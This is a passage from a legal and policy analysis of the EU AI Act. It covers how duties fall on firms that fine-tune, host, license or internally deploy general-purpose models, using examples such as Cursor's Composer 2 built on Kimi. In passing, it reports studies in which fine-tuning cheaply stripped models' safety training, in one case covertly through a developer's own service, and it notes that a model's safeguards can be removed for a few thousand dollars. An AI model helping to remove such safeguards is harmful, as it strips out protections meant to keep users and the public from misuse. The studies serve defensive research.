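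Suppose three unrelated firms in three countries build recruitment tools on the same model, and a flaw in the model makes each tool reject older applicants unlawfully. Each firm reports to its own national authority and may think its own changes caused the problem, and the model's developer may never hear about it. A single company running all three tools could spot the pattern in its own records.

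Dividing the work can also create a fault that can't be attributed to any single firm. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One predicts a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that prediction to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer data, within the limits it had planned for, and the system becomes more accurate. The alarm system now receives scores that its vendor never tested it with, and may miss patients whose condition is getting worse, even though neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

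Meyers and colleagues propose "value-chain neutrality" as a remedy, meaning that the law should not favour one way of dividing the work unless it has a good reason, such as making clear who is accountable. They accept that one firm should have the main responsibility before a product goes on sale, since several parallel assessments would be wasteful. Once it is on sale, they want every firm in the chain to make sure the others have the information they need to meet their duties and resolve incidents. They also recommend a shared system for reporting incidents across industries, with safeguards for trade secrets.

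Amazon, Microsoft, the IT company TCS and the Belgian telecoms regulator supported or contributed to that project. Large suppliers would gain from some of its other advice, such as lighter rules on written agreements with suppliers, but the information duty would bind them too. It would also remove one benefit of restructuring, because a firm could no longer avoid sharing what it knows by changing its role. A duty that applies to every firm could be hard to enforce against any particular one, as the Austrian father found when he asked about his child's data. The duty would work better if authorities could also name one firm that has to collect the information.

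Schnurr finds that the AI Act does not directly require a customer to tell the original provider that it has changed a system and become the new provider. Providers must register most high-risk systems in an EU database, so the original provider might find the modified version there if it knows to look.

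## Fine-tuning another firm's model and the EU's one-third compute rule

The AI Act spells out when a change to a high-risk system makes a customer its provider, but it has no such test for general-purpose models. Its recitals mention only that firms may modify or fine-tune a model into a new one, and that their duties should then be limited to the modification. In July 2025 the Commission supplied a test, based mainly on how much computing power the modifier uses. The threshold is so high that almost all fine-tuning falls outside the rules for general-purpose models.

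### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

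The original developer may not have disclosed how much compute it used to train the model. If the modifier can't reasonably know or estimate that amount, the Commission instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 operations if the original model carries systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 if it doesn't.

The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission has been inconsistent about how much the one-third figure matters. Under the guidelines, a smaller modification could still make the modifier a provider if it changed the model significantly. On a question-and-answer page, however, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third. A firm that stayed just under a third could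 cite that page in its defence.

### Working through the arithmetic

The Commission made the threshold relative because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more computing than training a small one on the same data. A common approximation appears in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a draft from April of that year:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

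Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words a model learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens takes 6×10^25 operations, so the threshold for a firm that modifies the model is a third of that, or 2×10^25. A firm that further trained all the parameters would reach the threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens, a third of the original data.

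Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the threshold. The legal product described in the introduction used about 30,000 questions. If each were 1,000 tokens long, training this model on them once would take about 7×10^19 operations, less than 1/250,000 of the threshold.

| Original training compute | Threshold if the modifier knows it | Threshold if the modifier can't know or estimate it |
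|---|---|---|
| 3×10^23, no systemic risk | 10^23 | 3.3×10^22 |
| 9×10^24, no systemic risk | 3×10^24 | 3.3×10^22 |
| 3×10^25, systemic risk | 10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |
| 6×10^25, systemic risk | 2×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |

In all four cases, the rule is stricter if the modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model. The threshold is then six times lower for the largest model in the table and 90 times lower for the 9×10^24 model. A developer can therefore free some of its customers from duties by publishing its model's training compute. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so if a developer's estimate is 6×10^25, the true threshold could be anywhere from 1.4×10^25 to 2.6×10^25.

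Under the relative threshold, a firm can face fewer obligations for modifying one of the biggest models than for training its own with the same compute. A firm that trains its own general-purpose model with 1.5×10^25 operations has to notify the Commission and assess the model's risks. The same firm could use 1.5×10^25 operations to modify the 6×10^25 model without meeting the indicator, even though the modified model would have taken 7.5×10^25 in total. This is possible with any original model above 3×10^25, because a third of its compute is more than 10^25.

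There is a smaller gap just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8×10^24 operations and so has no duty to assess systemic risk. Another firm then adds 2.5×10^24, which brings the total to 1.05×10^25 but is less than a third of the original compute. The April draft covered this case by adding the two amounts together, but the section on modifiers in the final version has no such rule. An annex does count the compute behind reused parameters when a provider works out whether its model carries systemic risk, but it doesn't make the second firm a provider. If the one-third indicator decides who is a provider, nobody has to assess the modified model for systemic risk. The gap affects only original models trained with between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 operations, but a developer trying to stay under the threshold would end up in that range.

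### What the modifier then has to do

A modifier that becomes a provider must document its changes, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of those data. If it is outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU. It doesn't have to reconstruct the original developer's records. If it releases a model without systemic risk under a free and open-source licence, it needs neither the technical documentation nor the representative. Endal and colleagues call the basic duties manageable, since a company needs most of these records for other reasons.

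The duties are much heavier if the original model carried systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier then takes on the systemic-risk duties described in the introduction, must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must report serious incidents. It can argue that its model falls well short of the most advanced ones, but not that its safeguards have removed the risk. A sentence in the April draft required a new risk assessment of the whole modified model. The final guidelines omit it, though a modifier could hardly judge the effect of its changes without testing the whole model.

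Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, in addition to imposing fines. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that, in practice, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

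### How the rule has changed

The April 2025 draft set much lower thresholds, fixed at about 3×10^21 operations for the basic duties and 3×10^24 for the systemic-risk duties, however large the original model was. A firm fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model would have taken on the basic duties after about 1.4 billion tokens. Under the final version, it can use 8.3 trillion before those duties apply, roughly 6,000 times as many. The threshold for the systemic-risk duties rose only sixfold for the same model.

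The one-third rule itself was unchanged as of July 2026. The Commission's official publication page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), listed no revised version in May 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises the July amendments to the Act and mentions no change for modified models. (It gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the official page dates them 18 July 2025.)

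The fixed compute thresholds may still change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the thresholds among the year's priorities. If the Commission raised the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26, the fallback for a modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute would rise to 3.3×10^25. The threshold for a modifier that does know it would stay the same.

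### Adding up several modifications

The Commission doesn't say whether successive modifications count together. The law firm Orrick points out this omission in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) and advises modifiers to keep a running total. If a company puts 6×10^24 operations into the 6×10^25 model every quarter, each update is well below the threshold of 2×10^25, but the fourth brings the total to 2.4×10^25.

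Adding up successive modifications seems the better interpretation. The Commission treats the original provider's model as one model throughout its life, including after updates. For systemic risk, it generally counts all the computing that contributed to a model's capabilities. It would be strange to ignore the running total only when a different firm modifies the model.

A chain of unrelated firms is harder to deal with. If three firms modify the model in turn, each using just under a third of the computing behind the version it received, the total grows from 6×10^25 to about 1.4×10^26 and no firm meets the indicator. The total could still nearly double if each firm had to compare its computing with that of the first model instead. Few firms could afford even one such modification today, but the Commission expects modifiers to use more computing over time.

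It is also unclear who must keep the records up to date when a modification stays below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it didn't make. The Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the provider about those changes, so Orrick suggests that providers put reporting duties and audit rights into their licences. It also thinks a modifier might become the provider by selling the model under its own name, as happens with high-risk systems. The guidelines suggest otherwise, because they make a modifier the provider "only if" it has changed the model significantly.

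### Fine-tuning through a subsidiary

In the scenario from Williams and colleagues mentioned in the introduction, a developer founds a separate company to get round a ban on certain training data. The AI Act contains no such ban, but a developer could try the same approach to avoid the duties the Act does impose. It might have a subsidiary fine-tune the model using less than a third of the original training compute, then claim that neither company has to document or assess the change.

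A parent company that provides a model cannot avoid its obligations by instructing a subsidiary to fine-tune it. Under the guidelines, any later development by the original provider or on its behalf belongs to the same model, however little compute it uses. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) stresses that the one-third threshold applies only to downstream actors. The parent must therefore update the documentation and apply its copyright policy to the new data. For a systemic-risk model, it must also keep assessing the risks.

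The words "on behalf of" also matter. On its AI Act service desk, the European Commission explains that the company that trains a model may not be the one in charge contractually, economically or technically. The Commission decides case by case under whose authority the training takes place. In a footnote to the guidelines, it adds that control over the model's weights (its parameters) may be an important factor.

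A subsidiary that works on its parent's servers and hands back the result is plainly acting for the parent, but one with its own managers, customers and copy of the weights could claim to be an independent modifier. The guidelines contain no presumption that companies in the same group act for each other, although the July 2026 amendments treat such companies together for the purpose of deciding who supervises an AI system. The Commission would have to show who was really in charge, as the French tax authority did with ValueClick. That would be easier if the subsidiary had no customers of its own and did only work its parent wanted to avoid.

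The footnote also affects unrelated firms that fine-tune a model through the developer's online service. The weights stay with the developer, so the change may count as the developer's own. A customer that wants to avoid becoming a provider could therefore choose this service over downloading a model.

Some developers have the opposite incentive and would want a subsidiary's work to count as their own. A model that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 doesn't have to comply until August 2027. Later versions from the same provider are legally the same model, so the Commission accepts that this grace period may cover a version released now, even under a new name. A developer could keep improving an old model, or pay a contractor to do so, without complying until 2027. It would lose the grace period only if it started over with another large pre-training run, the first and biggest stage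 of training.

The Commission chose this broad definition of a model because it couldn't find a good boundary between a minor update and a new model. That is a fair reason, but the definition favours established developers. An unrelated firm that modified the same older model, using more than a third of the compute used to train it, would immediately become the provider of a new model. Endal and colleagues find it unclear how that firm could meet its duties while the original provider still had until 2027 to meet its own.

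### How much a small modification can change

A small amount of computing after a model's main training can make it considerably more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues of techniques for doing this. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

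Suppose a firm applies such a technique to a model trained with 6×10^24 operations, using 1% as much compute (6×10^22 operations). On the relevant benchmark, the model now performs like one trained with 3×10^25 operations. A model actually trained with that much compute would be presumed to pose systemic risk, but the firm has used only about a thirtieth of the 2×10^24 operations that would make it a provider. A gain on one benchmark may not carry over to dangerous tasks. But some techniques, such as better prompts or access to software tools, involve no further training, so a measure of training compute doesn't capture them at all.

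Safeguards can be even cheaper to change. Several studies that Williams and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training at relatively low cost while leaving most of its abilities intact. One found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can do this by accident. In another, researchers covertly undid the safety training through a developer's own fine-tuning service.

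These studies date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have kept working on stronger safeguards since, so the results may not hold for the latest closed models. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verified cases of real harm from modified models, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. The evidence shows that compute is a poor guide to the risk of a modification, but not how often risky modifications happen.

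The AI Office's April 2025 draft assumed that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. The studies make that hard to accept as a general claim, though it is more plausible if the original provider has already allowed for small changes. The Commission argues that a provider can't foresee the effects of a very large modification, which implies that it can foresee, and should assess, the effects of smaller ones. Relying on the original provider's assessment may work if that provider controls access to its systemic-risk model, but not if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold, because its provider then has no duty to assess those risks.

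### Why the Commission chose a high threshold

The Commission set a high threshold for modifications mainly because it wants most companies to be able to build on existing models without excessive regulation. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a spokesperson points out that many European businesses don't develop their own general-purpose models. The article also reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the 10^23 threshold. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted over 900,000 by early 2025, and many of them seem to be modified versions of others. A low threshold for modifications could have brought thousands of small firms, researchers and hobbyists under the Act.

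Small firms would find compliance hardest. Williams and colleagues warn that these firms might leave the market, or ignore the rules, expecting no one to check. A firm that modifies a model may also know too little about the original to test it properly. Endal and colleagues report that businesses struggle even to work out whether the rules apply.

These are strong reasons not to impose the systemic-risk duties on every firm that fine-tunes a model. They are weaker reasons against the basic duties, which cover only the modifier's own changes and data. Under the draft, a firm fine-tuning the large model in the example would have taken on the basic duties after 1.4 billion tokens, more than 40 times the 30 million in the legal example. That threshold would have spared most small firms and helped regulators see much more clearly who was making serious changes to powerful models.

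### Three ways to regulate modified models

Williams and colleagues compare three policies, which governments can combine:

| Policy | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream modifiers | A regulator can act directly against a risky change | It covers many more firms, some of which can't identify or reduce the risks |
| Make upstream developers guard against risky modifications | The rules stay focused on a few well-resourced companies | Developers can't predict every change, and may restrict useful ones |
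| Clarify liability law or issue voluntary guidance | It needs no new regulatory regime | A regulator can't step in directly, and firms may have too little incentive to act |

They recommend starting with guidance and adding some protection against risky modifications to the rules for upstream developers. For example, a developer might have to run extra checks before letting a customer fine-tune with more than 10% of the original compute. They would regulate modifiers directly only where those firms could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. The EU's approach is broadly similar in that it puts most duties on the original provider and applies to only a few modifiers.

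They also suggest that any rule for selecting those modifiers should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, difficult to game and not too broad. The one-third rule is not too broad, and the fixed fallback makes it usable when the original model's training compute is secret. But it is a poor proxy for risk, and a firm could try to game it by splitting its work into several modifications.

A rule based on what a modification does would track risk more closely than one based on compute. It could apply, for instance, to anyone who trains a highly capable model on data about biological or chemical weapons. It would be harder to enforce, though, because a regulator can't see what data a firm has used, and someone who removes safeguards on purpose won't report it. The Commission's broader criterion, a significant change in systemic risk, already covers such cases in principle. But a firm below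 the one-third compute threshold has no duty as a model provider to test the modified model, so it may never find out that it has met that criterion.

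## Open-weight models and licences that exclude the European Union

The one-third rule matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download one and retrain it without asking the developer. A company that wants a general-purpose model in its product can also train its own or pay for access to someone else's, and its legal position differs in each case.

A company that trains a model and sells a product containing it in the EU is the model's provider. If the company instead pays for access to another developer's model, that developer is the provider, sets the terms of use, and can watch for misuse and close the account. If the company downloads the weights, the developer is normally still the provider, because the European Commission (2025) counts uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. The company then has duties only for the system it builds, and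 if it runs the model on its own servers, no outsider can monitor that copy or switch it off.

Most companies would want this arrangement even without the AI Act, because it saves them the cost of training and lets them keep confidential data on servers they control, so it is usually ordinary business by the introduction's test. Arbitrage is more plausible when the original developer uses a claim of openness, or the wording of a licence, to avoid its own duties.

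### What the Act waives for open-source models

The Act relieves providers of open-source general-purpose models of some duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

| Duty of the model's provider | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | Waived | Yes |
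| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reporting and security | No | No | Yes |

The waived duties mostly concern transparency, which publication is supposed to provide. The copyright policy and the summary of training data are still required because published weights reveal little about that data. For systemic-risk models, the main concern is capability, which publishing the weights doesn't reduce.

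To qualify, a developer must publish the weights with information on the model's architecture and use, and its licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, restrict use above a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. A developer may ask for credit and may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate.

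The developer can't charge for the model either, and the Commission treats some indirect charges as payment. A developer loses the exemption if users must buy support to get the model, if they can reach it only through the developer's own ad-funded website, or if they must hand over personal data for anything other than security. The developer can still sell optional support or a premium version.

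Licences from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, fall on both sides of this line. BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that the licence for its Kimi K2.5 model requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in revenue to display the model's name. This is an attribution requirement, so it is probably compatible with the exemption. The licence for Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026, is stricter. According to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million in any 12 months. Internal use is exempt from this requirement.

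The K3 clause looks like the separate commercial licence that the Commission rules out, so Moonshot probably can't claim the exemption for K3. Because the clause counts affiliates, a large cloud company can't escape it by hosting K3 through a small subsidiary. Alibaba has put a similar limit on its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, but releases the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under a standard open-source licence.

### Open-washing

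Critics accuse some developers of "open-washing", or claiming to be open while holding back much of what makes openness useful. Yew and colleagues list several ways to do this under the AI Act. A developer could withhold documentation, put the model behind a sign-up form, attach a restrictive licence, or release a model that few organisations can afford to run. It could also leave out the safety filters that a European business would need before using the model. They also note that the Act does not define a "free and open-source" licence.

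The Commission's guidelines, published a month after that paper, provide much of the missing definition. A developer clearly loses the exemption if its licence is restrictive or the instructions for use are missing. A sign-up form is acceptable only as a reasonable safety or security measure that doesn't discriminate, for example by country of origin.

The guidelines set no limit on how expensive a model may be to run. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3全面开源*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would need 2.8 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times the 32 gigabytes in a good desktop computer. Anyone may download K3, but most companies will have to pay a hosting firm to run it.

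A developer can also qualify without releasing any training data. Without the data, outsiders can use and alter the model but can't rebuild it or thoroughly check what went into it. The Commission's choice is defensible, since training data often include copyrighted or personal material that the developer has no right to publish.

Because the exemption waives so little, open-washing probably helps a developer's reputation more than it reduces its compliance costs. The most valuable waiver may be the one that spares foreign developers from appointing a representative in the EU to answer the AI Office's questions.

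### Licences that exclude the EU

A developer can avoid many more duties by declaring that its model is not for the EU. Suppose a Chinese developer supplies a model to an American company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Europe. Under the guidelines, the model reaches the EU market with the app, and the Chinese developer is normally the model's provider. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including as part of other firms' products, the American company is the provider of both the model and the app.

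Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* points out that the Commission doesn't explain how a developer must word the exclusion, and that developers who want to avoid compliance may see this as an opportunity.

Meta's acceptable use policies for Llama 3.2 (September 2024) and Llama 4 (April 2025) withhold the licence for multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The restriction doesn't apply to end users of products that contain the models, so an American company can build Llama 4 into an app and sell it in Germany, but a German company can't build the same app. Because Meta allows people in the EU to use such products, it would probably remain the models' provider despite the restriction.

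Tencent's community licence for Hunyuan-A13B, a language model from June 2025, is much closer to what the Commission requires. It states at the top that it does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. It also forbids using the model or its output outside the permitted territory.

Even Tencent's position isn't entirely safe, because it put the weights on a public website that people in the EU can reach, and the guidelines treat an upload for direct download in the EU as placing the model on the market. The guidelines also treat a developer as the provider if it first supplies its model to a company within the EU market, and they mention no exception for licences that exclude the EU. They don't explain how this applies to a worldwide download under such a licence.

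A company that sells a Hunyuan-based app in the EU breaches Tencent's licence and may also become the model's provider. Careful companies will choose another model, so a provider's duties fall mainly on companies that ignore the licence or don't know what their product contains. These companies are also the least likely to complete the required paperwork.

Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its multimodal models from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation. Its main concern was reportedly the GDPR's limits on training data, not the AI Act. Such an exclusion best fits the definition of arbitrage when the developer expects other firms to bring the model into Europe anyway, because if none do, the developer has only given up a market.

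### Could the integrator supply the missing information?

A company that became the provider in this way could take the architecture and the number of parameters from the published files, and run its own evaluations and adversarial tests. But it couldn't describe a training process it never saw, summarise data it never had, or show that the developer had respected website owners' copyright opt-outs.

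The guidelines may even place heavier obligations on a company that becomes the provider because of an exclusion than on one that retrained the model. A modifier's obligations cover only its own changes, but the guidelines set no such limit for a company that becomes the provider through an exclusion. Read literally, they would require a company that changed nothing to document the entire model.

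The Commission accepts gaps in the records of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025, if the provider discloses and justifies them. If Tencent's exclusion works, Hunyuan-A13B reaches the EU market only when another company launches a product there that uses it, so a product launched today would not qualify, however old the model is. An authority might still accept an honest list of gaps from the integrator, but it would not have to.

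### Cursor's Composer and Moonshot's Kimi

In March 2026 Cursor, an American coding tool made by Anysphere, launched its own model, Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the model's origin after users spotted references to Kimi. In Cursor's own account, *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes how Kimi K2.5 was trained further on data that emphasised code, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results.

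Moonshot said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor uses K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

| Job | Company | Likely role and duties for sales in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | Provider of the original model, with a copyright policy and a data summary, plus documentation and a representative if the exemption doesn't apply |
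| Retrained it as Composer 2 | Anysphere | Provider of the modified model, with documentation of its changes, a copyright policy and a summary of the data it added |
| Hosts the training and runs the model | Fireworks | No model-provider duties while it only supplies hosting |
| Sells the coding tool | Anysphere | Provider of the AI system, with few duties unless the system is high-risk |
| Uses the tool at work | A European software company | Deployer |

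Anysphere is a rare example of a modifier that seems to have exceeded the one-third threshold. According to eWeek, Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said Kimi accounted for roughly 25% of Composer 2's total training compute. By that estimate, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the original model's, or nine times the threshold. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, reported in April 2025 that no publicly available model met even the much lower threshold then under discussion.

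Cursor could dispute the calculation. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and it is unclear whether this includes the compute used for a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. But Cursor would have to exclude at least eight ninths of its compute to stay within the threshold. It could also argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* confirms that the guidelines exclude models limited to narrow tasks, but its examples, transcribing speech and enlarging images, are much narrower than writing software.

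Composer 2 may also be above the systemic-risk threshold. Moonshot reports that Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, has 32 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token) and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the formula in the previous section, that training took about 3×10^24 operations, and K2.5 had further training. If Composer 2 took four times as much compute as its base, K2.5, the total exceeds 10^25 operations. A provider has to include the compute behind weights it reuses, so Anysphere might have to notify the Commission even if K2.5 itself was below the threshold. The estimate is rough because Robinson's fraction was approximate and may not follow the Commission's method of counting.

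Cursor used the same base for Composer 2.5 in May, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor has not disclosed the data it added. A provider would have to outline those data in its public summary. Anysphere has since told two US House committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, citing geopolitical risk rather than European law.

### Monitoring and recall after publication

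A developer that hosts its own model can monitor it for misuse, fix faults quickly or withdraw it. Once the developer publishes the weights, it controls only later versions. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), but existing copies of K3 did not change.

The Commission can require a provider to recall a model. With an open-weight model, the provider can delete the official files and ask hosting companies to stop offering it, but private copies keep working. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on the CCP (2026) warned that companies can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Composer 2 is a mild example, since users revealed its origin.

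The committees were most concerned about hacking. They report that an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu was about as good at building complete cyber exploits as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They add that someone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committees want American companies to stop depending on Chinese models, so they have reason to emphasise the dangers. But an American open-weight model would be just as hard to recall.

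Public weights also weaken incident reporting, because even a developer that has to report serious incidents can't track the ones it doesn't know about. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the committees' findings on Airbnb, which uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day. Airbnb runs the models on servers in the United States and has no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. If the assistant failed because of a flaw in Qwen, no contract would oblige Airbnb to tell Alibaba.

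Hosting companies could fill part of this gap. Under K3's licence, large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that agreement could require them to report incidents and stop serving a faulty version. This clause probably disqualifies Moonshot from the open-source exemption, but it could also help the company monitor its model. It would not help against someone who runs a private copy in order to misuse it.

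### The case for open release

Because developers cannot recall downloaded models, customers can keep using them if a developer raises its prices, goes bankrupt or stops serving their country. Harvey, the legal software company from the introduction, spent years routing its customers' work through models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. In August 2026 it introduced Tenet, a version of Kimi K3 that it had trained further with Fireworks. Harvey says it wants law firms to be able to build and own specialised models.

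Harvey also had a good technical reason to choose K3. On a demanding benchmark of legal tasks, K3 met every criterion in 26.7% of cases, compared with 14.2% for Claude Fable 5, according to results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that Kimi reproduces on its website. That makes it hard to see the switch as an attempt to escape regulation.

Open release can also help a smaller developer compete. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model on their own chips. Customers can then choose between hosts, which limits what each can charge.

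The strongest safety argument for open weights is probably that they allow outside scrutiny. Researchers can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, repeat one another's experiments on an identical copy and study how the model works internally. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology was able to identify Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. BestHub reports that Moonshot's staff recognised Composer 2 as a descendant of Kimi by comparing the components that split text into tokens. With a closed model, the developer decides how much outsiders can examine and may change the model before anyone can confirm a result.

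The most vocal advocates on both sides of the debate over open-weight models have commercial interests. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which keeps the weights of its leading models private, has argued that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". Moonshot, which needs other companies' computers, says a broad, open ecosystem is the best setting for a technology as consequential as artificial general intelligence.

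The benefits of publishing a model's weights most clearly outweigh the dangers when the model can't do great harm if misused. Outside researchers may find a flaw in a model that can plan cyberattacks, but nobody can repair every copy. The Act is therefore right to deny the exemption to systemic-risk models. It doesn't forbid their release, so the developer has to do most of the work of reducing the risks before it publishes the weights.

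The Commission should normally hear about such a model in time, because a provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, often before training ends. But a developer whose licence excludes the EU can argue that it isn't a provider and doesn't have to notify the Commission, even though people in Europe can download the weights on the day of release.

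## Keeping the strongest models inside the company

A developer that never releases its model has a simpler argument against being subject to the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models than one whose licence excludes the EU. If only its own staff and software use the model, the developer may never place it on the market, and those duties may never start.

Researchers call this internal deployment. It can last for a model's whole life or only until the model is released. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Staff may use the model for office work or to help build its successor. For example, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models and has made training those models more efficient.

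### The provisions on in-house models

Four parts of the Act matter most. The first three are binding articles, while a recital only helps to interpret them.

| Provision | Effect |
|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a) | The Act applies to firms that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or put systems into service there |
| Article 2(6) | It does not apply to systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development |
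| Article 2(8) | It does not apply to research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, except for testing in real-world conditions |
| Recital 97 | A model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The model duties do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights |

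The Act clearly covers some internal use of AI systems, because putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for itself is therefore the system's provider. Article 2 has no matching phrase for general-purpose models. This difference matters because an internal coding agent is rarely a high-risk system, so few duties apply to it as a system. The duties to assess systemic risk, secure the model and report serious incidents all fall on the model's provider.

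### Two readings of the Act

On the narrow reading, the Act largely doesn't cover an unreleased model. Lawmakers wrote "placing on the market" for models and left out "putting into service", and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This reading is also the closest to what most people would understand by a market.

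Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against relying on that reading, because the Act may cover models that they only deploy internally. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out the most persuasive argument for this:

1. A company gives staff in its Dublin office a coding agent built on an unreleased model.
2. The agent is an AI system, and the company has put it into service for its own use in the EU.
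3. Under Recital 97, the model inside the agent now counts as placed on the market.
4. The company therefore has the normal duties of a model provider, including those for systemic risk if the model is capable enough.

Pistillo adds that the Commission's guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market. The weak point is the exception in Recital 97. If the agent only summarises meetings, the model duties don't apply. If it writes code for a product that the company sells, they probably do, though the company could argue that the agent wasn't "essential" because its engineers would have managed without it. Using the agent for research on a successor that may never go on sale is even harder to classify.

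The table applies both readings to an American company with an office in Dublin.

| Use of the unreleased model | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before anyone uses it for work | Outside | Outside |
| Dublin staff use it to summarise meetings | Outside | Outside |
| Dublin staff use it to write code for products | Outside | Probably inside |
| American staff use it to design a successor and share the results with Dublin | Outside | Possibly inside, because people in the EU use its output |
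| Researchers build it only to study deceptive behaviour in a laboratory | Outside | Outside |

The broad reading seems better for everyday work in European offices, because it gives effect to the sentence in Recital 97 about a provider's own systems. But a company could still reorganise so that only staff in the United States use the model and its output stays there, and neither reading would then clearly apply.

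### How far the research exemption stretches

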